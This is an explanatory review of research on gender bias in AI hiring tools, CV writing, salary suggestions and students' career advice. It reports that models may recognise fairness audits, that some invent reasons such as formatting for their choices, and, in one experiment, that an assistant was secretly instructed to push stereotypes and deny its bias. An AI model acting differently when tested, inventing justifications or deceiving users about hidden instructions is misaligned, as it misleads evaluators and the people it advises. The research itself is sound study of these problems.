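Position bias can reverse the result of an audit that doesn't control for it. Assuming the effects of order and gender add together, if Rozado had always listed the man first, the models would have chosen the woman only about 43% of the time and appeared to favour men.

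*Can AI Judge You?*, an Indian study from November 2026, found that four newer open models preferred the CV they saw last, so coming first doesn't always help an applicant. Two of the models chose the stronger of two CVs less than half the time when it came first. Randomising the order would stop this bias from consistently harming the same applicants, but the outcome would still depend partly on luck.

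### Why the studies disagree

Two studies from 2024, which tested different kinds of system, are often cited for opposite conclusions. Wilson and Caliskan found that models favoured men's names, while the JobFair benchmark, which used real anonymised CVs, found bias against men.

Wilson and Caliskan used three embedding models, which turn a whole text into a list of numbers. Such a system ranks CVs by how similar their numbers are to the job description's. Changing the name on a CV changes its numbers slightly, so an association between men's names and the language of a job can directly affect the ranking. Each model scored 39,814 combinations of a job description and 80 equally qualified candidates, according to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026). JobFair tested ten chat models on jobs in healthcare, finance and construction. Seven were significantly biased against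 men in at least one of these industries, according to the summary by Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). Wilson and Caliskan's result is still relevant to software that searches for CVs by similarity, but employers can't use it to predict what a chat model will do.

Newer chat models may have smaller gaps. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 CVs from 11 occupations. The models rated each CV on seven criteria, such as skills and experience, which the researchers combined into a score out of 100. Women scored 0.02 to 0.33 points higher than men, depending on the model and on whether the CV stated gender or only implied it through a name. None of these differences was significant.

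That doesn't prove that the two models are unbiased, because their scores for the same CV changed from run to run. The same study tested JEV, a system that returns probabilities instead of writing text and gives almost the same score every time. JEV favoured women by only 0.12 to 0.16 points, but the difference was significant. The variation in GPT-6 Luna's scores could easily hide a bias of that size.

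The form of the question can even reverse which gender a model favours. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no, but women when An and colleagues asked it for a score. The form of the question may not be the only reason, because the two studies also used different CVs and possibly different versions of the model. Still, a finding that GPT-3.5 favours men is incomplete unless it specifies the task.

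*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested six fairly small open models on 332,044 job ads from an Indian government jobs portal. For each ad, the model had to recommend either "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". The prompt described them as equally qualified, so gender was almost the only difference between them. Most of the models favoured men, but their answers varied widely. Mistral's Ministral recommended the woman only 1.4% of the time, while Google's Gemma did so 87.3% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 was the most balanced, at 41%.

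These percentages come from a forced choice without a CV, so they probably exaggerate what would happen to real applicants. They also depend heavily on the prompt. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama 3.1 to be disagreeable, the share of women it recommended fell to 11%. When they told it to be very open to new experiences, the share rose above 95%. About 2% of the ads stated a preference for a man or a woman, and the models mostly followed it.

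All six models read the same Indian ads, so the country can't explain the differences between them. Comparing one model's results across several studies is a better way to judge the effect of country. GPT-4o favoured women in An and colleagues' experiment, in JobFair, and in the studies on Mexico and Japan.

*Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026), the Mexican study described earlier, tested only GPT-4o. The researchers built CVs from common Mexican names, large employers in Mexico and addresses in its three biggest cities. They had the model score the CVs from 1 to 10 in batches of ten, which they reshuffled after switching the genders. In five of the six jobs, all except truck driving, CVs labelled as female scored higher, usually by 0.06 to 0.3 points.

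Hoffstedde and colleagues tested GPT-4o and four other models on 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, with prompts in Japanese. On average, women scored 0.16 points higher than men out of 10. GPT-4o had the largest gap relative to the variation in its scores, and only Llama 3.3 had no significant gap. Women also scored higher on "Japanese workplace cultural fit", although they hold only about 11% of management positions in Japan. The CVs were American ones that Claude had converted into the Japanese format, so the study can't show how models would treat the careers of real Japanese applicants.

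### Names, instructions and the wording of the job ad

Making gender more obvious can increase the gap. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's gender, the share of women chosen rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and assigned the labels evenly, the models chose women and men equally often.

Hoffstedde and colleagues also found that removing names almost eliminated the gap, but this was nearly inevitable because the two versions of each CV differed only in the name. Real CVs can reveal gender in other ways, such as a women's college or a period of maternity leave. The software also replaced each removed name with a placeholder, which led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the CVs.

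Telling a model to ignore gender is less effective. In the Japanese study, an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender made no significant difference. A similar instruction in the Mexican study reduced the effect in some jobs but did not eliminate it. Gerszberg and colleagues tried asking models for fair treatment and for reasons, and neither request reliably reduced bias. Asking for reasons made models hire 15% to 40% fewer people overall, depending on the rest of the prompt.

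The wording of the job ad can also affect how models score men and women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared ads written in agentic language (words about drive, leadership and achievement) with ads written in communal language (words about warmth, care and cooperation). Across six open models, agentic ads lowered the scores of female candidates, and communal ads partly reversed this. Two employers using the same model to fill similar jobs could therefore get different gender gaps if they word their ads differently.

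Models may also recognise that they are in an audit. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five recent models sets of four applications that were identical apart from the names. The models ranked the candidates as equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But an audit that shows a model several identical CVs at once may reveal little about how it ranks applicants who really differ. The results the paper discusses in detail concern race, but the same problem would affect a test of gender. Gao and colleagues partly avoided this problem by showing one applicant at a time.

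### Do the scores track qualifications?

A model could treat women and men equally and still be bad at choosing applicants. For example, a tool that chose applicants at random would pass a gender audit. Researchers therefore also test validity, meaning whether a model chooses the better-qualified candidate and ignores information irrelevant to the job.

Whether models favour men or women is hard to test with real applications, because people disagree about which applicant is better. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of CVs in which one is known to be better. The researchers started with a CV that met all of a job's requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker version, or added one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. Nine models had to choose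 the better candidate or decline to choose.

When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 chose correctly in 83% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 44% to 50%. When they differed by three, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 chose correctly at least 98% of the time. Most models' mistakes consisted of declining to choose, which does less harm than picking the weaker candidate if a recruiter then reads both CVs. On real CVs collected from Reddit, accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on average.

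The researchers also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates of different genders and races. The correct response was to decline to choose, but most models picked a candidate in more than 10% of pairs. Some invented a reason, such as better formatting, when the two CVs were formatted similarly. When the researchers didn't allow ties, the models generally chose white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

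When one candidate was better qualified, however, the models overrated weaker candidates at similar rates whatever their race or gender. This suggests that gender mostly acts as a tie-breaker and seldom overrides a clear difference in qualifications. It would also explain why Rozado found a large gap when models chose between similar CVs and almost none when they scored each CV separately. A tie-breaker can still matter a great deal. Castleman and colleagues suspect that applicants for competitive jobs often differ only slightly in qualifications, and an employer with hundreds of similar applications may have many near-ties at the cut-off.

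Yes-or-no answers can miss large differences in qualifications. *Can AI Judge You?* tested this by adding or removing qualifications in 210 CVs for 14 jobs. Scores from 0 to 100 generally responded to the changes better than yes-or-no answers did. In one example, the average score that a model called MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineering applicant fell from 72 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed from the CV, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time. Yes-or-no answers could also hide a small gender bias, so Gao and colleagues' callback gaps may miss differences that would affect a ranking.

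Scores can also vary between runs of the same model. Ul Haq and colleagues ran the same CVs through each model seven times and compared the resulting shortlists of five. On average, a single run left out 18% of the candidates on GPT-6.1 Sol's typical shortlist and 30% of those on GPT-6 Luna's, partly because the models often gave several candidates the same score near the cut-off. For any one applicant, this variation could matter more than gender. But it affects women and men alike, unlike a consistent gender gap, which keeps favouring the same group.

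## Can a hiring tool be fair on average and biased in particular occupations?

A hiring tool can be fair on average and still be biased in particular occupations. In a large experiment from November 2026, six language models gave women and men almost the same average score, but they marked women down in jobs that mostly men do and men down in jobs that mostly women do.

Researchers at Bocconi University reported the experiment in *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They had the models write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the American labour market, about 60 per model for each occupation. The models then rated how well the candidates suited the job and recommended a salary. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, an article on a Russian technology news site, lists the models as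 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers chose at random whether a prompt described the applicant as a woman or a man and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Any consistent difference between the women's and men's CVs must therefore come from the stated gender.

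Most of the audits in the previous section changed only the name or gender on a finished CV. The Bocconi experiment also covers the writing of the CV, which matters because an applicant can now write a CV with one language model and an employer can then score it with another.

### Separating the writing from the scoring

If a model scores a woman's application for an electrician's job lower than a man's, it may be reacting to her gender, or her CV may be weaker because the model that wrote it described her differently. To tell these explanations apart, the Bocconi researchers also changed the stated gender on finished CVs and compared the scores.

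The invented scores in this table show how the comparison works.

| | Labelled as a woman's | Labelled as a man's |
|---|---|---|
| CV written for a woman | 72 | 73 |
| CV written for a man | 74 | 75 |

The woman's CV scores 72 and the man's scores 75, a gap of 3 points. Relabelling her CV as a man's raises its score to 73, so 1 point of the gap comes from biased scoring. The other 2 points must come from the text, because the two CVs now have the same label. If S(text, label) is the average score, the calculation is:

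S(woman, woman) − S(man, man) = [S(woman, woman) − S(woman, man)] + [S(woman, man) − S(man, man)]

The first bracket measures bias in scoring and the second measures bias in writing. A paired-CV audit uses the same text for both candidates, so it can detect only bias in scoring and would miss two-thirds of the gap in this example.

Antipov reports an experiment that found both kinds of bias. Models could score the same document differently when its gender label changed, and the wording that models had chosen for women and men also affected the scores. A woman could therefore be disadvantaged both when a model wrote her CV and when a model scored it.

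Economists call the first effect direct discrimination. The second is an example of systemic discrimination, in which a decision passes on a disadvantage from an earlier stage even if the decision-maker treats identical CVs identically. The Bocconi researchers looked for this in an early version of their project, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), which they presented at a seminar two years before the final paper. According to a summary by Elass, the bias against women in that version was larger when models both wrote and screened the applications.

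### What models write about women and men

The women's CVs in the Bocconi experiment more often emphasised friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties. Antipov notes that these qualities rarely help anyone get promoted. This communal language resembles the relational adjectives that GPT-5 used for the Italian women graduates described earlier.

Older models did the same in other kinds of document. In 2023 Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT and another model write reference letters, and found that the letters for women used more words about warmth and those for men more words about leadership. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) used 32 names, four for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and had GPT-3.5 score CVs with those names and write new CVs for them. The CVs GPT-3.5 wrote for women showed less work experience than those it wrote for men.

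A larger experiment also found differences in age and experience. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 CVs for 54 occupations, using typically male or female names (Stanford University, 2025). Their paper in *Nature* reports that ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced than the men, and that it gave older men higher ratings when it evaluated CVs. Women in the American workforce aren't systematically younger than men, so the age gap in the CVs doesn't simply reflect workforce statistics.

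Missing experience could hurt an applicant more than a warm tone, because even a recruiter who doesn't know the applicant's gender would have reason to prefer the CV with more experience. But ChatGPT had to invent these careers from little more than a name and an occupation. It has much less opportunity to shorten an applicant's career when she supplies her own dates and job titles.

People also describe women and men differently. Bocconi University's *When Your Career Is Decided by Adjectives* describes a study by Casarico, Baltrunaitė and Rizzica of 25,000 real reference letters, written over ten years for the academic job market in economics. Referees more often called men brilliant and women hardworking, and candidates called brilliant tended to have a better start to their careers. A model trained on human writing may have learned this habit from texts like these. However, the adjectives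 may not have caused the difference in careers, because the candidates may have differed in other ways.

### Can an employer hide gender by removing names?

Some employers remove names from applications so that recruiters can't discriminate by gender. The Bocconi researchers tested how much gender information this leaves behind. They removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender from the CVs, then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell whether a model had written each CV for a woman or a man. The classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing.

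Blind screening of model-written CVs may not hide gender very well. Removing names worked in the studies by Rozado and by Hoffstedde and colleagues because the CVs were otherwise identical. But if a model has written different text for women and men, the text can reveal gender without the name.

Bot Mutiny points out that the 81% figure applies only to the texts in the experiment. It doesn't mean that a recruiter could identify the gender of 81% of real applicants. The researchers trained the classifier for this task, and the models wrote the CVs from prompts that stated the applicant's gender. A screening model may also ignore clues that a classifier can find.

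The same accuracy would be less useful in a job with few female applicants. Imagine 100 applicants, 10 of them women, and a classifier that is right 81% of the time for each gender. It would label about 8 of the women as women, but also about 17 of the 90 men, so about two-thirds of the CVs it labelled as women's would belong to men. Of the 100 applicants, a screening tool that penalised this kind of wording would hurt more men than women, but a much larger share of the women.

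An applicant can't necessarily solve the problem by writing in a less feminine way. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers were less likely to hire women for male-dominated jobs when the women's cover letters used less feminine language. That evidence is about human employers, and the Bocconi results can't show whether the same is true of models.

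### How opposite gaps cancel out

The models scored women about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women make up less than 10% of workers, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where women make up more than 80%. Across all 98 occupations, the average gap was close to zero.

The researchers also simulated the first round of selection. In the occupations with less than 10% women, women's chance of getting through was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's. If half the men got through, for example, about 45% of the women would.

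The next table shows how an overall audit could miss this, using two hypothetical jobs with 1,000 equally qualified applicants each. In each job, the tool advances 50% of the majority gender and 45.2% of the minority gender. The 4.8-point difference comes from the experiment's result for women in male-dominated jobs. Applying the same difference to men in female-dominated jobs is an assumption.

| | Women applying | Men applying | Women advanced | Men advanced |
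|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job done mostly by men | 100 | 900 | 45 | 450 |
| Job done mostly by women | 900 | 100 | 450 | 45 |
| Both jobs together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 495 | 495 |

Overall, the tool advances 49.5% of women and 49.5% of men. But in the male-dominated job, women's share falls from 10% of applicants to 9.1% of the shortlist, and men's share falls similarly in the other job. The tool therefore makes both jobs slightly more segregated.

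Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, makes the stronger claim that a model could appear fair on average without being fair in any single occupation. His comments appear in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions to the study. What he describes is possible, but the largest gaps are in the most gender-segregated jobs, so a model could treat women and men equally in an occupation that employs similar numbers of both.

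Carrasco Farré also cautions that the differences are small, and expects them to matter mainly because a tool can repeat them across thousands or millions of applications. He recommends auditing hiring tools one occupation at a time.

If about half of applicants pass, such an audit would need roughly 1,700 women and 1,700 men per occupation to reliably detect a 4.8-point gap, assuming it compares separate groups and records only whether each person passes. Most employers don't get that many applicants for one kind of job, though using pairs of matched CVs or numerical scores would lower the number needed. The Bocconi experiment had 360 CVs per occupation, divided between six models, so it is better evidence about groups of similar occupations than about a single one, such as electricians.

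Random assignment shows that stated gender changed the scores, but it doesn't explain why the gap differs between occupations. Jobs done mostly by men also differ from other jobs in pay, physical demands and much else. The gap may depend on some of those differences instead of on the share of women.

The researchers registered the experiment in May 2024, before running it on the models in the final paper. The public entry (Elass, 2024) describes a plan for 45,000 CVs and three versions of each prompt: one for a woman, one for a man and one that doesn't mention gender. The main outcomes are gender differences in the CVs and in screening rates. The entry doesn't mention opposite gaps in male- and female-dominated jobs, so it doesn't show whether the researchers predicted them. A pattern found afterwards is more likely to be a fluke, but other studies have found something similar, including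 the Mexican study by Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa described earlier.

The 2024 version of the paper reported discrimination against women on average, while the published version reports almost no average gap. Newer models could explain the difference, since Gao and colleagues also found that the preference for men had disappeared in models released after GPT-3.5-turbo. A different selection of occupations could also have changed the average, even with the same models.

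### The gap in suggested pay did not cancel out

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended salaries averaging 1.6% lower for women than for comparable men. On a monthly salary of $5,000, that is about $79, or nearly $950 a year. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially large, the difference reached about $186 a month.

A tool could therefore pass an audit of interview rates and still disadvantage women on pay. Gerszberg and colleagues found a sharper version of this contrast in older models. Carrasco Farré notes that 1.6% is far below the real gap between women's and men's pay. An employer that followed the recommendations exactly might shrink its pay gap. But the 1.6% figure compares people with the same qualifications, while the overall pay gap also reflects differences in jobs and hours.

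The results were less uniform when the researchers signalled gender through a name instead of stating it. In occupations with large pay gaps, five of the six models still recommended less for women, but GPT 5.4 tended to recommend more. An employer can't assume that its tool has the average bias of the models in the study.

### Human employers show a similar pattern

Researchers had already found opposite biases in different occupations among human employers. In *Gender composition predicts gender bias* (2023), Galos and Coppock reanalysed more than 70 experiments from 26 countries. In each experiment, researchers had sent employers fictitious applications and randomly varied the applicant's gender. Some found discrimination against women and others against men.

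Much of the disagreement came from the choice of occupation. Being a woman reduced an applicant's chances in jobs that mostly men do and improved them in jobs that mostly women do. Because the male-dominated jobs tended to pay better, equal and opposite gaps in hiring can still leave women worse off financially. Men who want to work in nursing or childcare lose opportunities too, but usually in lower-paid jobs.

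This makes the Bocconi result more believable, since models trained on human writing could easily have learned a pattern that exists in human hiring. It also weakens the case that language models make things worse, because an employer that replaced a biased recruiter with an equally biased model would have the same problem. Researchers would have to give recruiters and models the same applications for the same jobs to find out whether women and men would gain or lose from the change, and the Bocconi experiment didn't include human recruiters.

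### Why do some audits find that women are ahead in every job?

Carrasco Farré thinks that opposite gaps in different occupations explain why earlier studies of models contradicted each other, and they probably explain part of the disagreement. A study that tests mostly receptionists and one that tests mostly mechanics could reach different conclusions about the same model. For example, the entry-level assistant and coordinator jobs in Gao and colleagues' audit might have produced more favourable results for women than construction jobs would have.

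But some studies found an advantage for women across a wide range of jobs, rather than opposite gaps that cancel out. Rozado found that models preferred women in all 70 professions he tested, although the preference wasn't statistically significant for carpenters. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 27 models on 177 occupations and found an average advantage for women over otherwise comparable men.

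It helps to separate a model's general lean towards one gender from the way its preference changes between occupations. A simple formula for a woman's advantage in a particular job is:

advantage = lean + slope × (women's share of the job − 50)

The lean is the woman's advantage in a job that employs equal numbers of women and men. The slope measures how much her advantage grows with each additional percentage point of women in the job. The table shows two imaginary models with the same slope, 0.06. The first has no lean and roughly matches the Bocconi scores at both extremes. The second leans towards women by 4%.

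| Women's share of the job | Model with no lean | Model with a lean of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.7% | +1.3% |
| 50% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 95% | +2.7% | +6.7% |

The second model would favour women in every job, but more so in jobs that women already do. Rozado's result is compatible with such a model, and his borderline case, carpentry, is one of the most male-dominated jobs. GPT-4o's scores in Mexico also fit, since women scored higher in five of the six jobs, all except truck driving. The real relationship may not be a straight line, and researchers can't directly compare percentages from a forced choice between two people with scores.

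Post-training affected models' stories in a similar way, raising the overall share of women but barely changing how jobs ranked by that share. If hiring tools behave like this, developers could remove the average gender gap and leave the differences between occupations almost unchanged.

The Indian study by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi fits this explanation. Its six models recommended women at very different overall rates, but across occupations the rates generally followed stereotypes, lower in male-dominated jobs and higher in female-associated ones. eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools 'Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles'* reports that the researchers ran more than 40 million simulations and found that most of the models recommended equally qualified women for lower-paid work.

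These models saw no CVs, so the study is better evidence of what they associate with the jobs than of how they would treat real applicants. It is also hard to know how many applicants such models affect. Rochana Chaturvedi told The Register (2025) that companies usually don't disclose which models they use.

### Can instructions or more detail remove the bias?

Telling the model to be neutral is the simplest remedy, but it changed very little in the Bocconi experiment. Carrasco Farré considers this one of the study's most important practical findings because, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias. The finding also agrees with the result of a similar instruction in the Japanese study.

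Telling the models to favour women had a much larger effect, raising women's scores by more than 20%, over seven times the gap it would have to correct in the most male-dominated occupations. The instruction raised women's scores regardless of occupation, including in jobs where women already had an advantage, so it changed the lean in the formula but did not correct the slope.

A gentler instruction might overcorrect less, but it would have the same limitation if it applied equally to every job. An employer could write a different instruction for each occupation, favouring women in some and men in others. To do that accurately, the employer would need to measure the gap for each job and model, and again whenever the developer updated the model. It would also be deliberately treating applicants differently because of their gender.

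When the researchers gave the models details of a candidate's education and experience, the CVs the models wrote for women and men differed less. Bot Mutiny suggests that concrete information leaves the model less room to invent a generic profile. The 81% classifier result comes from the main experiment, so gender may be harder to detect in CVs that applicants produce from a full account of their careers. But the extra details didn't remove the bias in scoring.

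Models add unsupported content even when they have a complete CV to work from. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026), three open models rewrote real CVs to match real job ads from eight occupations. Depending on the conditions, 37% to 74% of the rewritten sentences contained something that the original CV didn't support. The study doesn't compare women and men, but stereotypes can enter a real applicant's CV through invented content like this.

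The rewriting also greatly changed which candidates came top. Pappalardo ranked candidates by how closely their CVs resembled the job ad, as some screening software does. After one round of rewriting, more than half of the original top five in a group of 20 had fallen out of the top five. For an individual applicant, losing that place could easily matter more than a 2.7% gender gap in scores.

Removing or replacing the unsupported content eliminated nearly all the apparent improvement in how well the CVs matched the ads. But more than a third of the original top five still lost their places, so wording can affect a ranking even when the facts are right. Checking a CV for errors therefore wouldn't fix a description that is accurate but stereotyped, such as one that presents a woman who led a project mainly as a helpful colleague.

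## Do models steer students towards gendered subjects and careers?

Some language models suggest different subjects and careers to female and male students, especially when they know little else about the student. A student's gender can also change the feedback a model writes on schoolwork, though this effect varies a lot between models. There is much less evidence that gender changes the grades models give. No published study appears to have followed students from a chatbot's advice to the subjects or jobs they chose.

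Students come across these models in at least three ways. They ask which subjects or careers would suit them, they get help with writing, and they receive comments or marks from software their teachers use. Careers advice can steer a student directly, while a comment on an essay could do so only indirectly, for example by changing what a girl thinks she is good at.

### Why early advice could matter more than a hiring decision

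A hiring tool can only reject people who apply, and those it rejects can apply to other employers. But if a girl gives up physics at 16, she may never qualify for an engineering degree, and she will then be missing from the applicants at every engineering firm, however fairly those firms hire.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Due, Das and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT's advice to children at the ages when their school systems require them to make choices: 10 and 15 in the English and Danish versions of the test, 12 and 16 in the Catalan, and 16 in the Hindi.

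However, a 10-year-old who asks a chatbot about jobs may soon forget the conversation, and will hear about jobs for years from parents, teachers and friends, who have biases too. Due and colleagues cite research in which parents were more likely to expect sons than daughters to work in science and technology, even when the children had the same results in mathematics. A chatbot that was less biased than a girl's parents might widen her options.

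To show that early advice matters, researchers would first need to know how many students ask for it. *Contaminated Collaboration* cites a survey in which the share of students using AI rose from 66% to 92% between 2024 and 2025, but those figures cover any use, not just careers advice. Researchers would then need to show that the advice differs between girls and boys with the same interests and grades, that it changes what students choose, and that the change lasts.

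The most convincing test would give students the same AI adviser, randomly vary whether it is given their gender, and compare which courses they enrol in. If 20% of girls normally choose a subject, reliably detecting a fall to 18% would take about 6,000 girls in each group.

### Advice on subjects and careers

Due and colleagues used ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They gave it a child's name and age and asked for a list of ten things the child could become. For each age they used ten popular girls' names and ten popular boys' names, and repeated every request eight times. In all four languages, the girls' lists contained significantly fewer jobs in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) than the boys' lists. In a small pilot in English, the lists for "Anna" averaged 2.4 STEM jobs and those for "John" averaged 3.6.

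Some differences appeared only within a category. In English, 10-year-old girls and boys received almost the same number of suggestions for specialised medical jobs (24 for girls and 25.5 for boys). But 13 of the suggestions for girls were paediatrician, compared with 3 for boys.

Due and colleagues also added a favourite school subject to the request. When the subject was mathematics, all ten suggestions were in mathematics. Gender may therefore affect the suggestions most when a child gives the model little other information, although a model could still suggest that girls become mathematics teachers and boys become engineers.

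*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) asked three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, to recommend universities and master's programmes for 360 invented students. The students covered every combination of three genders (male, female and transgender), three economic backgrounds and 40 nationalities, and each model received each request ten times. The models steered men towards engineering and computer science, and women towards social sciences and development studies.

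The researchers also scored how well the recommendations matched a student's interests. They sorted programmes into five broad fields, such as natural sciences or engineering and technology. The score is the number of fields that appear in both the student's interests and the recommendations, divided by the number that appear in either, so a perfect match scores 1. For example, if a student is interested only in engineering and the recommendations cover engineering and social sciences, one field out of two matches and the score is 0.5.

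| | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Women | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Transgender students | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Men's recommendations matched best in all three models, but these scores should be treated with caution. The basic request didn't mention any subject, so a recommendation had no stated interest to match unless the researchers added one. The averages are also inconsistent. Every invented student had both a gender and an economic background, so Llama's average should be about the same however the students are grouped, but it is 0.70 across the genders and 0.63 across the economic backgrounds. Unusable answers might explain this discrepancy, but it is nearly as large as Llama's gap between men and women.

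The result for students with an engineering background is easier to interpret. In one version of the request, the student was in the final year of an engineering degree and had a strong academic record and excellent internships. Women and transgender students still received many suggestions for social policy programmes. An engineer might want to study policy, but a model that ignored gender would suggest it to men just as often.

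When the request mentioned gender and no other personal details, the models' top suggestions for women and men were often similar. Mistral most often recommended computer science to both, while Llama most often recommended computer science to men and data science to women. Suggestions for transgender students differed more. Mistral most often recommended social work to them, and the other two models most often recommended gender studies. All three models are small and fairly old, so larger or newer ones may give different advice.

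In the study by Ullasci and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5 showed no clear gender difference in the jobs it suggested to 24 invented Italian graduates. If gender had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance 27% of the time for job titles and 38% for industries. Women received five of the six suggestions in human resources, and men received six of the nine in operations, technical work and manufacturing. But women also received seven of the twelve in the technology industry.

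The equivalent figure for the adjectives was 0.2%, which is much stronger evidence of a difference. Besides the leadership words mentioned earlier, GPT-5 used practical words such as "responsible" and "determined" 37 times for men and 21 times for women. This result may be a little less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treats all the adjectives as independent, even though the model gave three in each of three answers about the same person.

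The model was given these graduates' degrees and fields of work. Its advice to someone still choosing a degree could be different. *Beyond Names* (Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested educational recommendations in Italian, a language in which word endings often reveal the speaker's gender. For example, an undecided boy would write "indeciso" and a girl "indecisa". Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recommended STEM subjects less often when only such endings were changed from masculine to feminine.

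Masculine endings had a disadvantage too, because the models recommended a narrower range of subjects. Up to 76% of the bias found with names was present with the endings alone, so an Italian student can't hide their gender from a chatbot just by leaving out their name.

A model may also apply a stereotype that doesn't fit the student's country. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) looked at the names that models produced for people in different academic fields. It reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced no women's names for engineering and technology when the prompt was in Persian. Yet women make up about 70% of engineering and STEM graduates in Iran, according to a UNESCO figure the paper cites. This is evidence about what models associate with a subject, but they might still give an Iranian girl good advice.

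Real questions usually contain more detail than the questions in these tests. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, collected questions posted on sites such as Reddit and Quora, including requests for advice on courses and universities. They wrote a male and a female version of each question and compared how much information the answers contained. Across all the education questions, neither gender had a significant advantage. The answers to most individual questions did differ, but some favoured women and others men, so the differences largely cancelled out.

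A student who asks only one question doesn't benefit from that cancelling out. But some of the differences between answers may be random. The study measured how much information each answer gave, and two equally detailed answers could recommend very different careers.

### Help with writing

A writing assistant could influence students without giving them careers advice, if they adopt its descriptions of women and men. *Contaminated Collaboration* tested this with 123 university students, most of them close to graduating and 89 of them men. Each student wrote a career plan for a fictional recent graduate described in a short biography. The four biographies each had a male and a female version that differed only in the name and pronouns. Every biography included two experiences that showed leadership or independence and two that showed care or cooperation.

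The researchers randomly assigned the students to write without AI, with a "neutral" assistant, or with a deliberately biased one. Both assistants ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and students who used one had to send it at least three messages.

The researchers created the bias by giving the model hidden instructions that described men as naturally ambitious and suited to leadership, and women as naturally warm and suited to collaboration. The researchers also told the model to suggest stereotypical jobs and to deny being biased if asked. The experiment therefore tests what happens when an assistant is strongly biased, but it can't show how biased ordinary assistants are.

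The first of its two measures is the agency gap. A program labels each sentence in an essay as agentic (about drive, independence or achievement) or communal (about warmth or cooperation), and the essay's agency score is the share of sentences labelled agentic. The agency gap is the average score for essays about men minus the average for essays about women.

The second measure is the stereotype congruence rate, the share of essays that recommend a job stereotypical of the person's gender. A job counts as stereotypically female if more than 60% of American workers in it are women, and as stereotypically male if more than 60% are men. Other jobs are neutral and never count as a match. The table shows both measures for four imaginary essays.

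| Essay about | Agentic sentences | Recommended job | Women in the job | Stereotypical match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 8 of 10 | Software developer | 21% | Yes |
| A man | 6 of 10 | Journalist | 41% | No |
| A woman | 6 of 10 | Social worker | 84% | Yes |
| A woman | 4 of 10 | Software developer | 21% | No |

The essays about men have an average agency score of 0.7 and those about women 0.5, so the agency gap is 0.2. Two of the four recommendations match a stereotype, so the congruence rate is 50%.

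A fair assistant can have a congruence rate above zero. If it recommended software development to everyone, only the essays about men would count as matches, so the rate would be 50% with equal numbers of essays about men and women. The rate is therefore most useful for comparing groups of essays.

The next table gives the actual results.

| | No AI | Neutral assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
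| Students | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| Agency score, essays about men | 0.750 | 0.676 | 0.723 |
| Agency score, essays about women | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.481 |
| Agency gap | 0.117 | 0.032 | 0.242 |
| Essays recommending a stereotypical job | 18 (45%) | 16 (39%) | 30 (71%) |

The biased assistant mostly affected the essays about women. Their average agency score was significantly lower with the biased assistant than in either of the other groups, while scores for essays about men didn't differ significantly between groups. Of the students who wrote about a woman with the biased assistant, 70% recommended a stereotypically female job, compared with 15% of those who used the neutral one.

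The students didn't seem to notice the bias. When asked in a survey whether anything about the AI's suggestions had been unusual, none of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported anything. On average, they also rated the AI's influence on their recommendation slightly lower than the students with the neutral assistant did.

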